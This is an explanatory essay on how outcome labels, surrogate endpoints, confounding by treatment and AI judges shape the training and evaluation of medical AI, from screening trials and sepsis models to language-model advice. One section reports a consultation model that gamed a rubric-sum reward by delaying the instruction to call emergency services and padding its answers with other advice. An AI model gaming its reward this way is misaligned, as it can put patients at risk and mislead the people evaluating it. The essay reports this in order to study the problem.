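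The researchers' way of counting failures probably favoured MRI. By 2024, the extra scans had found 36 cancers. About a quarter of the tumours measured at least 17 mm, and three cancers had reached the lymph nodes. If these had counted as failures, the MRI group would have had more than three failures, so the researchers seem to have left out cancers found by the extra scan. Under that rule, a 20 mm invasive tumour counts as a failure if a mammogram finds it, but not if MRI finds it two years earlier. This is reasonable if the earlier diagnosis improves the woman's chances, but the trial has not yet shown that it does. Gudmundsson reports that longer follow-up is needed to measure any effect on deaths, and that the tool lacks regulatory approval for clinical use.

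### Surrogate endpoints

Both trials used a surrogate endpoint, an earlier and easier measurement that stands in for the outcome that matters. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told The Straits Times that researchers use the interval cancer rate as a surrogate because breast cancer mortality takes so long to evaluate. A surrogate can shorten the wait, and if it is more common than the final outcome, researchers also need fewer patients.

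The statistician Ross Prentice proposed an influential criterion for surrogates in 1989. A test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. Correlation between the two is not enough. The surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect, so that for patients with the same surrogate result, the treatment makes no further difference to the final outcome. With T for the final outcome, S for the surrogate and Z for the treatment, the condition is:

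P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Patients who had extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, researchers randomly assigned patients who had responded to such a drug to receive either it or a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 taking a placebo. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, which served as the surrogate outcome, but more than doubled the death rate, probably because they could cause fatal heart rhythms.

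Interval cancers are more plausibly linked to death. Salim and colleagues describe them as biologically aggressive, with a relatively poor prognosis. But fast-growing tumours are the most likely to appear between screens, and finding one a few months earlier may not save the woman. So we can't tell from their poor prognosis how many deaths a lower rate of interval cancers would prevent.

AI-supported screening could also affect deaths without changing the number of interval cancers, which would violate Prentice's criterion. Suppose AI helps a radiologist find a tumour that would otherwise have been found at the next screen. The woman would not have had an interval cancer either way, but treatment two years earlier might save her life. The interval cancer rate also misses the harm to a woman with an overdiagnosed cancer, who would not have had an interval cancer but may suffer from treatment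 she didn't need.

Waiting to compare deaths is not a practical alternative for a trial like MASAI. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 20% of women with an interval cancer die of it, compared with 5% of women whose cancer is found at screening. Finding 11 interval cancers at screening instead would then prevent fewer than two deaths among some 53,000 women, a difference too small for any trial of realistic size to detect.

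Researchers can instead combine several early measurements into a surrogate index, which Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues proposed in 2019. The index is a model that predicts the final outcome from the early measurements, built using older records with both. Researchers then apply the model to everyone in a new trial and compare the average prediction in each group. Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California, where employment over the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect over nine years. The method assumes that the early measurements together capture the treatment's whole effect on the final outcome, and that they predict that outcome as well in the new trial as they did in the older records.

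MASAI's counts show how AI-supported screening could break these assumptions. With the same invented percentages, and no deaths among women without a diagnosis, the predicted numbers of deaths are:

AI-supported reading: 338 × 0.05 + 82 × 0.20 = 33.3

Standard reading: 262 × 0.05 + 93 × 0.20 = 31.7

The index predicts slightly more deaths with AI, even though the AI-supported group had fewer interval cancers. If AI brought diagnoses forward, some women in the standard group have undiscovered cancers, and the index counts these women as healthy. If the extra cancers found with AI were harmless, the index wrongly predicts that some will be fatal. Adding tumour size and subtype to the index could reduce the second error but not the first, because undiscovered cancers have not been measured.

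## Outcomes shaped by treatment and access to care

Outcome labels can be misleading even if a hospital follows every patient for as long as necessary. An outcome depends on both how ill the patient was and what doctors did, and the label doesn't separate the two. If a patient with pneumonia survives, the infection may have been mild or the treatment may have been good.

Statisticians describe this problem with potential outcomes. Let A = 1 if a patient receives a treatment and A = 0 if not. Let Y(1) = 1 if the patient would die with the treatment, and Y(0) = 1 if the patient would die without it. The patient's record contains only one of the two:

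Y = A · Y(1) + (1 − A) · Y(0)

The effect of a treatment on a patient is Y(1) − Y(0), the outcome with treatment minus the outcome without it. Nobody can observe this difference, because only one of the two outcomes happens. Kaul and Khurshid argue that this limits how much doctors can learn about treatment from their own patients. Expert labels therefore don't remove the problem, although experts can also draw on trials and on knowledge of how a disease works.

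### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced rules that people could read, including one that said patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

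Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but the pneumonia patients with asthma in the data really did die less often than the others. Hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, and that treatment worked well enough to more than offset the added risk. Access to care probably contributed too. The abstract of *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, suggests that people with asthma pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner.

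Invented numbers show how dangerous the pattern could be:

| | With asthma | Without asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of death without intensive care | 20% | 10% |
| Patients who receive intensive care | All | None |
| Deaths in the hospital's records | 5% | 10% |

A model trained on these records predicts a 5% risk for patients with asthma and 10% for the others. Both predictions are correct as long as care stays the same. But if the hospital uses the model to send the lowest-risk patients home, 200 of every 1,000 patients with asthma will die instead of 50. More data from the same hospital would only make the estimates more precise, and a test on held-out patients would confirm them. Expert labels would have been safer, because doctors already knew asthma was dangerous.

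The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but they could change the weight on asthma by hand. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks too, but they had no way of knowing what other patterns of this kind the networks had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model that people could still read, using records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that patients with these conditions also received earlier or more aggressive care, and suggest that experts delete or redraw such parts of the model.

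This is a sensible precaution, but it works only if someone notices the error. Doctors will question a pattern that contradicts what they know and overlook one that fits their expectations, so the model is again partly limited by what experts already know. Deleting the asthma term also leaves the model without the correct untreated risk, which is 20%, and other inputs, such as wheezing, may still reproduce part of the misleading pattern.

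### Reweighting the untreated patients

Inverse probability weighting, the remedy for censored records, can sometimes also recover the untreated risk from records of ordinary care. It uses only the patients who went untreated, and gives more weight to those who resemble treated patients. Let e(x) be the probability that a patient with characteristics x receives treatment. For n patients, the estimate is:

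untreated risk = (1/n) · Σ (1 − Aᵢ) · Yᵢ / (1 − e(xᵢ))

Suppose doctors give intensive care to some of the patients without asthma after all. They treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones:

| | Severe pneumonia | Mild pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 500 | 500 |
| Untreated patients | 100 | 400 |
| Deaths among the untreated | 16 | 16 |
| Weight of each untreated patient | 5 | 1.25 |
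| Weighted deaths | 80 | 20 |

Of the 500 untreated patients, 32 (6.4%) died. This is lower than the true untreated risk because most of these patients had mild pneumonia. The weighted total is 100 deaths among 1,000 patients, which gives the true risk of 10%.

As with censoring, the weights can't account for reasons that nobody recorded, such as a doctor's impression that a patient was exhausted. The method also assumes that every kind of patient has some chance of going untreated.

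Patients with asthma violate that assumption. All of them received intensive care, so 1 − e(x) is zero and there are no untreated patients to weight. The problem may go unnoticed if software estimates their chance of treatment at 98% instead of 100%. The formula then returns an untreated risk of zero, because there are no untreated deaths to add up.

A handful of untreated patients would help very little in estimating the death rate without treatment. If five of 1,000 patients with asthma had not received intensive care, each would count as 200 people. If the true death rate without intensive care were 20%, there would be a 33% chance that none of the five died, and the estimate would then be 0%. With two deaths it would be 40%. The five would probably also be unusual, since a doctor must have had some reason to leave them out.

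### Health-care cost as a label for need

Unequal access to care can distort a label even when no single treatment is responsible. American health systems use commercial algorithms to select patients for programmes that offer extra nursing support and appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one that did not receive race as an input and whose label was the patient's total medical cost in the following year. They compared its scores with the later health of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

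The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, later care cost $5,147 per Black patient and $4,995 per White patient. But Black patients were sicker at the same score. At the 97th percentile, above which the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

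Hospitals and insurers spend an average of $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, lower trust in doctors, and discrimination. Because of this spending gap, a model that predicts costs accurately underestimates the needs of Black patients.

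To measure the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation used information about patients' health that no algorithm would have in advance, so a new label alone would probably not achieve as much. The researchers tested that separately by training three models in the same way on different labels and comparing the 3% of patients whom each scored highest:

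| Label used in training | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients but changed the models' overall accuracy much less. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have had little reason to prefer one label over another.

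The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the manufacturer and the researchers replaced the cost label with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is a better label than cost, but it leaves out undiagnosed illness. If Black patients have more undiagnosed illness, the true gap is larger than these figures suggest. Obermeyer and colleagues also found that Black patients were sicker as measured by blood pressure and laboratory results, which depend less on a doctor's judgement. However, these results exist only for patients who had the tests.

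### Predictions that change the outcome

Once doctors act on a model's predictions, those predictions affect the outcomes that researchers later use to check the model. Suppose a model divides 2,000 intensive care patients into two equal groups. With full treatment, 30% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would die. But doctors see the predictions, conclude that treatment is futile for the high-risk group, and withdraw it, and 60% of that group die.

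At another hospital, doctors use the same model to give the high-risk group extra care, and its death rate falls to 10%. The model's AUROC changes as follows:

| | Deaths in the high-risk group | Deaths in the low-risk group | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hospitals use the model | 300 | 100 | 0.66 |
| Doctors withdraw treatment from the high-risk group | 600 | 100 | 0.77 |
| Doctors give the high-risk group extra care | 100 | 100 | 0.50 |

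Using the model has caused 300 deaths at the first hospital, where it now appears more accurate than before. At the second, using it has saved 200 lives, but it appears to do no better than guessing. If the hospitals judged the model by its accuracy, the first would keep it and the second would abandon it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) calls the first case a harmful self-fulfilling prophecy.

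Checking calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, would reveal the change, because the model predicted a 30% death rate and the actual rate was 60%. But a common response to poor calibration is to update the model on recent patients. The updated model would predict a 60% risk for the high-risk group, making treatment seem even more futile. Perfect calibration isn't evidence of benefit either. If patients with a predicted risk of 30% still die 30% of the time after doctors start using the model, acting on its predictions has not changed the death rate in that group.

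A hospital can withhold the model's predictions for a random sample of patients, as it can with software that advises against laboratory tests. Comparing death rates between these patients and the rest shows whether the model helps.

### Learning treatments from sepsis records

Some researchers have tried to use patient outcomes directly to learn which treatment works best. The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ damage. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but they disagree about the doses. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning, in which software uses rewards to learn a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation.

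The AI Clinician system learned from intensive care records at one American hospital. The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps and grouped patients with similar measurements into states. At each step, the system could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It received a reward if the patient was alive after 90 days and a penalty if not. The researchers then tested it on records of 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units, using death in hospital as the outcome instead of 90-day survival.

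Komorowski and colleagues estimated the value of the doctors' sepsis treatment at 56.9 on a scale from −100 to 100, and that of the AI Clinician's policy at 84.5. If we ignore a small discount for later rewards, 84.5 corresponds to a death rate of about 8%, compared with the actual rate of 16.4% in the test hospitals. The paper also notes that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years, so it would be remarkable if different doses of two existing treatments could halve deaths.

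No patient received treatment from the AI Clinician. The figure of 84.5 came from off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from records of patients treated under an old one. The usual method, importance sampling, extends inverse probability weighting to a series of decisions. If π_new and π_old are the probabilities that the new policy and the doctors would choose the treatment a the patient received in state s at step t, the patient's weight is:

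w = Πₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_old(aₜ | sₜ)

If the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each decision, the weight is zero for any patient whose doctors departed from it even once. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) show how few patients this leaves in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Their cohort had 19,275 patients with sepsis and an average of 13 decisions each. If doctors had a 50% chance of matching the policy at each decision, a patient's whole treatment would match once in 8,192 cases, so only about two patients would have a nonzero weight.

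Komorowski, Celi and Aldo Faisal, who had worked on the AI Clinician, were among Gottesman's co-authors. The team trained similar policies and found that they tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. As in the asthma example, treatment had shaped the outcomes in the data. Nearly all of the sickest patients had been treated aggressively, and many had died. The data had no untreated patients who were as sick, so it could not correct the software's estimate that minimal treatment might be better.

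The policies were also unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their sorting of patients into 100 states from different random starting points, the resulting policies matched the original on only 26% of treatment choices. The results also depended on the evaluation method. One method, which relied on a model of how patients respond, produced an estimate so optimistic that it would require every patient to survive. Another, which combined such a model with weighting, rated the learned policy above the doctors, but this advantage disappeared with weighting alone.

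Komorowski and colleagues also supported the AI Clinician by reporting that deaths were least common among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses it recommended. But doctors tend to give unusual doses to patients who are doing badly, and very high doses can differ more from the recommended ones. The patients whose doses differed most from the recommendations could therefore be the sickest even if the recommendations were worthless.

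In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) also questioned the claim. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) published more details of their work in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*.

A single four-hour step can include a blood pressure reading taken after a dose, so the software may treat the effect of the dose as the reason the doctor gave it. *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues of how such misalignment affects sepsis models, and *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) examines step length.

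### A benefit that disappeared in stroke patients

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how easily an apparent benefit can arise. The study used a Korean registry to train a policy for choosing anti-clotting drugs after a stroke. The outcome was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Among 44,894 patients, the policy appeared to outperform doctors by 0.0069 reward units (p = 0.048). When the reward also penalised early deterioration, the estimated advantage rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

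Patients with severe strokes receive different drugs and end up more disabled, whatever the drugs do. Rhee therefore trained another model to predict each patient's disability from information recorded before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for the difference:

reward = −(actual disability − predicted disability) / 6

A patient predicted to score 4 who ended at 3 would count as a success, while one predicted to score 1 who ended at 1 would count as neutral. When Rhee also corrected the penalty for early deterioration in this way, the policy's advantage fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.291). When the outcome was disability after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

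The apparent benefit was not robust, since the difference between the two policies shrank when the predicted score was subtracted from the reward. Rhee concludes that the original reward contained information about how ill patients were to begin with, but this can't fully explain the change. The predicted score is fixed before treatment, so subtracting it should change the value of both policies by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. The smaller difference suggests that the evaluation method had not fully adjusted for severity.

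A standard sensitivity check did not reveal the problem. It suggested that only a very strong unrecorded factor could explain the larger estimate, but the bias came from severity, which the registry recorded. Rhee estimates that the correction may also remove about a quarter of any real treatment effect. The study has a single author, at a company's research centre, and covers one registry, so other researchers need to check how common the problem is.

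*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) applies offline evaluation to language models, where the same difficulties arise. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) studies how AI advice affects critical care doctors, and defines the optimal treatment as the one experts rated highest. This avoids confounding in the labels, but the labels can then be no better than the experts' judgment.

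### Which tasks are most exposed

The amount of damage that treatment does to a label depends on what the model is for:

| Task | What the label has to show | Effect of treatment on the label |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Whether the disease was present at the time of the test | Usually small |
| Prognosis | What will happen to the patient under current care | The label becomes outdated when care changes |
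| Choice of treatment | What would happen with and without the treatment | Half of the answer is missing for every patient |

Treatment after a scan can't change whether the scan showed a tumour, so it rarely distorts labels from biopsies and prompt confirmatory tests, although many patients never have these tests. The risk grows with the time between the first test and the one used to label it. EchoNext's developers, for example, allowed up to a year between an ECG and the echocardiogram used to label it. If a doctor prescribed heart drugs in the meantime and the patient's heart recovered, an ECG recorded when the heart was weak could be labelled healthy.

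A prognostic model can be accurate and useful even when its labels include the effects of treatment, as with the models of recurrence after prostate surgery. The pneumonia model went wrong because it predicted prognosis when the hospitals needed guidance on treatment.

Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their study. Ideally, a hospital would choose patients for the extra-care programme based on how much each would benefit, but health systems assume that the people with the greatest needs will benefit most. Changing the label from cost to health gives a better measure of need but doesn't test this assumption.

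### Recovering the missing outcome

Randomisation is the most reliable way to learn what would have happened under another treatment. If chance decides who receives it, the treated and untreated groups are alike on average, even in ways that nobody recorded. Researchers can also use trial data to train a model to predict the treatment's effect. When each patient has a probability e of being treated, they can give every patient this label:

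Z = Y · A / e − Y · (1 − A) / (1 − e)

In a trial that treats half of the patients, treated patients who die can be labeled 2, untreated patients who die −2, and survivors 0. The average label then measures the treatment's effect on the death rate, although no single label measures the effect on that patient. If 5% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients die, the average is 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15, so treatment prevents 15 deaths per 100 patients. The labels are so noisy that learning how the effect varies between patients takes far more data than learning who is likely to die.

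Researchers can apply a trial's result to other hospitals only if they assume that the patients and care there are similar enough to those in the trial. Some trials would also be unethical, such as one that sent pneumonia patients with asthma home at random. But a trial is justifiable when doctors don't know which option is better, as with many decisions about sepsis.

In target trial emulation, which the epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins set out in 2016, researchers write the protocol of the trial they would like to run, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. The protocol specifies who could enter the trial, which treatments it would compare, what it would measure and when follow-up would start.

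This prevents some serious mistakes. If researchers count pneumonia patients as treated when they reached intensive care at any point during their stay, anyone who dies in the first hour, before getting there, counts as untreated. That makes intensive care look better than it is. When the protocol starts follow-up on arrival and specifies how soon treatment must begin, researchers have to decide how to count those early deaths. Emulation still assumes that the records include every important reason for the doctors' decisions. It also requires that some patients of each kind received each treatment, so it couldn't have fixed the problem with the asthma data.

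Natural experiments don't require researchers to know the doctors' reasons. They use something close to chance that affects treatment, such as the differences between emergency department shifts that Mullainathan and Obermeyer studied. Suppose 80% of pneumonia patients receive intensive care when beds are free and 8% die, while only 60% receive it when the unit is nearly full and 9% die. The estimated effect of intensive care on the risk of death is:

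(8% − 9%) / (0.80 − 0.60) = −5 percentage points

The calculation assumes that a shortage of beds affects deaths only by keeping patients out of intensive care. If staff are also overworked when the unit is full, some of the extra deaths have another cause and the estimate exaggerates the benefit of intensive care. The result also applies only to patients whose treatment depended on whether a bed was free. Hospitals would find beds for patients with asthma in any case, so this comparison wouldn't reveal their untreated risk either.

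These methods depend on different assumptions, so researchers can have more confidence in a result that several of them support. Rhee checked the stroke policy with several methods, including a natural experiment and a comparison of changes over time. Researchers can also use records to decide which trials to run. In Rhee's data, the estimated effect of treatment was 4.6 times as large in some stroke-severity groups as in others, and Rhee proposes using this difference to design a randomised trial.

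## Outcomes as a signal for medical advice from language models

A mammography model outputs a score, and a later diagnosis shows whether the score was right. A language model that answers a question about chest pain may list five possible causes, recommend a test, warn against a drug and explain when to call an ambulance. Hospital records rarely show whether all of that advice was good. Developers therefore rely mostly on clinicians to judge the text, or on another AI model that applies clinicians' criteria.

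### How developers grade medical answers

Language models first learn medicine from text. Kaul and Khurshid compared the training data of 20 medical models, 16 of them language models. The language models had learned from sources such as web pages, journal articles and clinical guidelines, and some had also learned from patients' notes and scans. As far as Kaul and Khurshid could tell, none had learned from records that pair treatments with their outcomes.

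Clinicians' judgment then guides further training and testing. A clinician may choose the better of two answers or check one answer against a rubric, which is a list of criteria for that question. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, explains that rubrics suit medicine because a question can have several good answers. A language model drafted each of the benchmark's rubrics, and physicians revised it until they had no more changes.

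The quality of such labels depends on who provides them. *SafeMed-R1* (2026) used 160 physicians to review questions and answers for a medical model, and 47% of them were in their first or second year of residency. *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) tested automatically generated rubrics and treated physicians' rubrics as the upper bound on performance, so the experiment assumed that generated rubrics could not do better than experts' rubrics.

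OpenAI released a much larger rubric test, HealthBench, in May 2025. It has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians in 60 countries, according to *Dissecting HealthBench*. Some criteria describe what an answer should include and others what it should avoid. GPT-4.1 grades each answer by which criteria it meets. OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 and GPT-4o scored 0.32, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

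OpenAI also tested whether doctors could write better answers than its models. Doctors who edited answers from its September 2024 models improved them, while doctors who wrote without AI scored lowest. By April 2025, GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored doctors, and OpenAI reported that doctors who saw these models' answers no longer improved on them.

This result doesn't show that the models had more medical knowledge. Doctors rarely write chat-style replies, as OpenAI acknowledges, and a longer answer has more chances to meet the criteria. If a doctor corrected an error that no criterion covered, the score would not rise. Only an independent source of truth could show whether doctors' edits still improve the advice.

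### An AI judge that agrees with clinicians

OpenAI checked GPT-4.1 as a judge by comparing its verdicts with 60,896 physician grades. The model agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) describes a repeat of this check on 3,000 of the 29,511 responses. The F1 scores for "met" and "not met" averaged 0.707, close to the 0.709 that OpenAI had reported. The measurement is therefore reproducible, but it only measures how well the judge agrees with physicians, not whether its verdicts are accurate.

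Kaul and Khurshid show how little such agreement can reveal. They examined 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and exactly two clinicians had judged whether an answer was factually accurate:

| GPT-4.1's verdict | Both clinicians said accurate | Clinicians disagreed | Both clinicians said inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 3,175 | 1,050 | 246 |
| Inaccurate | 221 | 208 | 205 |

All three agreed in 3,175 + 205 = 3,380 cases, or 66.2%. Even if they were right in all of those, the table is consistent with GPT-4.1 being either less or more accurate than the clinicians. Its accuracy was 66.2% and theirs about 88% if it was wrong in every other case, but 100% and about 79% if it was right in every other case.

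Neither extreme is likely. GPT-4.1 agreed with one of the clinicians in most of the disputed cases, and it is unlikely to have been wrong every time. But the lower figure isn't a true minimum, because the clinicians and GPT-4.1 could all make the same error. At least 12% of the clinicians' labels must be wrong, since at least one clinician was mistaken in each of the 1,258 cases where they disagreed.

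The table also shows that GPT-4.1 was a lenient judge, passing 246 of the 451 answers (55%) that both clinicians found inaccurate. These passes had little effect on overall agreement because inaccurate answers were uncommon.

Clinicians may also be repeating written guidance when they grade. Kaul and Khurshid studied HealthBench Professional, a 2026 benchmark built from clinicians' own conversations with AI. A guideline or similar document directly supported about 86% of its criteria on clinical facts or decisions. In practice, doctors follow guidelines only 55% to 60% of the time. Kaul and Khurshid suspect that clinicians defer to documents when grading in the abstract. The comparison is loose because some departures from guidelines are mistakes.

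### Training a model on a judge's scores

A judge's errors matter more when developers use its scores as training labels or rewards, because the model then learns to produce whatever the judge scores highly. The main example in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) is software that writes up a doctor's visit. If the note leaves out the advice to seek emergency care should chest pain return, and the judge's rubric has no item on follow-up instructions, the note passes. Training on such verdicts can make the omission more common.

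AI judges may miss omissions even when told to look for them. Across eight cited judge designs, they detected added or altered facts well but could barely distinguish a complete note from the same note with a fact removed. Judges told to look for completeness still did little better than chance. *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, a global health study, attributes the gap between human and AI graders mainly to the humans' knowledge of the clinical context.

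Abou Mrad and colleagues also describe a consultation model whose reward was the sum of its scores on rubric items. The model could delay the decisive instruction, such as to call emergency services, and make up the lost points by adding other advice. Judged by physician criteria held back from training, its answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's. In another study, judges with a rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without one rated its answers lower for factual correctness.

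Several teams have reported benchmark gains from training on judges' scores, and in two cases clinicians who didn't know which model wrote each answer also rated the answers favourably. But Abou Mrad and colleagues found that none of these studies prospectively compared judge-made labels with clinicians' labels on independent clinical measures. They recommend that models trained this way for high-risk, open-ended judgments remain investigational until independent testing supports their use. If developers claim that patients benefit, this testing needs to include patient outcomes, because a panel of clinicians could miss the same errors as the judge.

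### Few evaluations use real outcomes

Kaul and Khurshid also classified the studies in a systematic review of language models in clinical medicine. Of 4,609 evaluations, 789 nominally concerned treatment, and 702 of those (89%) took their correct answers from guidelines or human opinion. Only 16 of the 4,609 were reusable benchmarks about treatment with real outcomes. All 16 used observational records, where confounding is a risk, rather than randomised trials. An AI model made the classifications from titles and abstracts before people checked them, so the counts may be slightly wrong.

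An example from Kaul and Khurshid shows that official documents can fail as a substitute for outcomes. The developers of a medication benchmark had an AI model check answers against drug labels before pharmacists reviewed them. Kaul and Khurshid tested this AI check with a question about a real patient whose chronic pancreatitis resolved after she took ivacaftor, a cystic fibrosis drug. The label doesn't cover that use, and Google's Gemini model confirmed the wrong answer, "ineffective". When it also received the published case report, it chose "effective, with low certainty". Low certainty is appropriate because one patient's recovery can't prove that the drug worked.

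Kaul and Khurshid propose training models on long-term patient records and testing them on the results of randomised trials. A fair test would need results published after the model's training data ended, because the model could have memorised earlier results.

They answer three main objections, the first of which is privacy. They reply that medical models already train on sensitive patient data, and that treatment effects concern groups, so developers can use techniques that limit what a model learns about any individual. This only partly answers the objection, because a language model trained on full notes can memorise details about one person, and strong privacy protection tends to reduce accuracy.

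They concede that most patient databases are too fragmented for large-scale training. American law requires standard formats, but two hospitals can still use the same field differently. They call for investment and a gradual shift. They also point to a dataset of about 400,000 critical care patients that researchers can already use.

Trials also have flaws, such as too few patients, dropouts and narrow entry rules. Kaul and Khurshid reply that these features are visible in a trial's design, so a model can learn to account for their effect on the result. That seems feasible for known biases with many examples, but it would not show how a drug affects people whom trials routinely exclude.

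### Scoring against the final diagnosis

The easiest outcome to attach to a medical case is often the patient's eventual diagnosis. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested an OpenAI reasoning model against physicians. The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. According to EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning*, the model's suggestions included the final diagnosis in up to 78% of cases from established case conferences, and its first suggestion was right in more than half. The first-suggestion figure is more informative, because a longer list is more likely to include the right diagnosis.

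The researchers also used 76 real emergency department cases, testing diagnoses at three points between triage (the first assessment on arrival) and admission to hospital (Michigan Public, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing*, 2026). Physicians rated the answers without knowing whether a person or the model had written them. According to epocrates, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis at triage in 67.1% of cases (51), compared with 50.0% to 55.3% (38 to 42) for attending physicians. With so few cases, chance could account for part of the lead.

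This kind of score is outcome-based only if the final diagnosis comes from something more definitive than another doctor's reading of the same notes. A biopsy or scan after triage would qualify. One of the emergency patients had lupus, which doctors diagnose by combining symptoms with blood tests, so the diagnosis still depends partly on judgment. Human graders also have to decide whether a "nearly correct" diagnosis is close enough. Scoring only the diagnosis leaves the rest of the advice ungraded, including whether the patient should go home.

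### Learning from what happened next in the record

Some models already learn directly from later events. The four remaining models in Kaul and Khurshid's comparison, none larger than a billion parameters, read sequences of medical events instead of language. A sequence might include a diabetes diagnosis, a prescription, a blood test and a hospital admission. A model can learn to predict each event from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next word. If a hospital used such a model to simulate 100 possible futures for a patient and 15 included a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk would be 15%. One of the four, MOTOR, instead learns to predict the time until an event.

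Clinicians don't have to label these sequences, because every later event serves as a label for the earlier ones. But the models learn what happens under current care, so they could repeat the error of the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. They also can't discuss a patient's options in words.

In *Training Large Language Models to Predict Clinical Events*, Turtel, Wilczewski and Skotheim (2026) applied a similar idea to a language model. They took notes from 702 hospital admissions and split each record at a random time before discharge. Gemini 2.5 Flash read the earlier notes and wrote questions about what might follow, such as whether the patient would need a ventilator. In a separate step, it used the later notes to answer the questions. This produced 6,900 questions, about a quarter of which had the answer "yes".

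The researchers trained OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b by reinforcement learning. For each question, the model produced four chains of reasoning, each ending in a probability p that the event would happen. The reward was the log score, which is log p if it happened and log(1 − p) if it didn't. This is the cross-entropy penalty used for the mammography risk models, with the sign reversed.

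Training then made the better-scoring attempts more likely. A prediction of 90% scores −0.11 if the event happens and −2.30 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 70%, predicting 90% scores −0.76 on average and predicting 70% scores −0.61, so the reward favours predictions that match the true chance.

On 500 held-out questions, training raised the AUROC from 0.699 to 0.799. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened, fell from 0.199 to 0.145. Before training, the model scored no better than a constant guess of 24.8%. GPT-5 scored 0.146, but the 500 questions came from only about 50 admissions, so the trained model's small lead is weak evidence that it predicts better. Lightning Rod, the company behind the study, adds that leading models may have seen the hospital dataset during training.

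Turtel and colleagues also claim that the model's reasoning improved. Gemini preferred the trained model's reasoning in 84% of 50 comparisons. But this is again an AI judge's opinion, and Gemini also wrote the questions and assigned the labels. The study included no predictions by doctors, so it can't show whether the model predicts better than they do.

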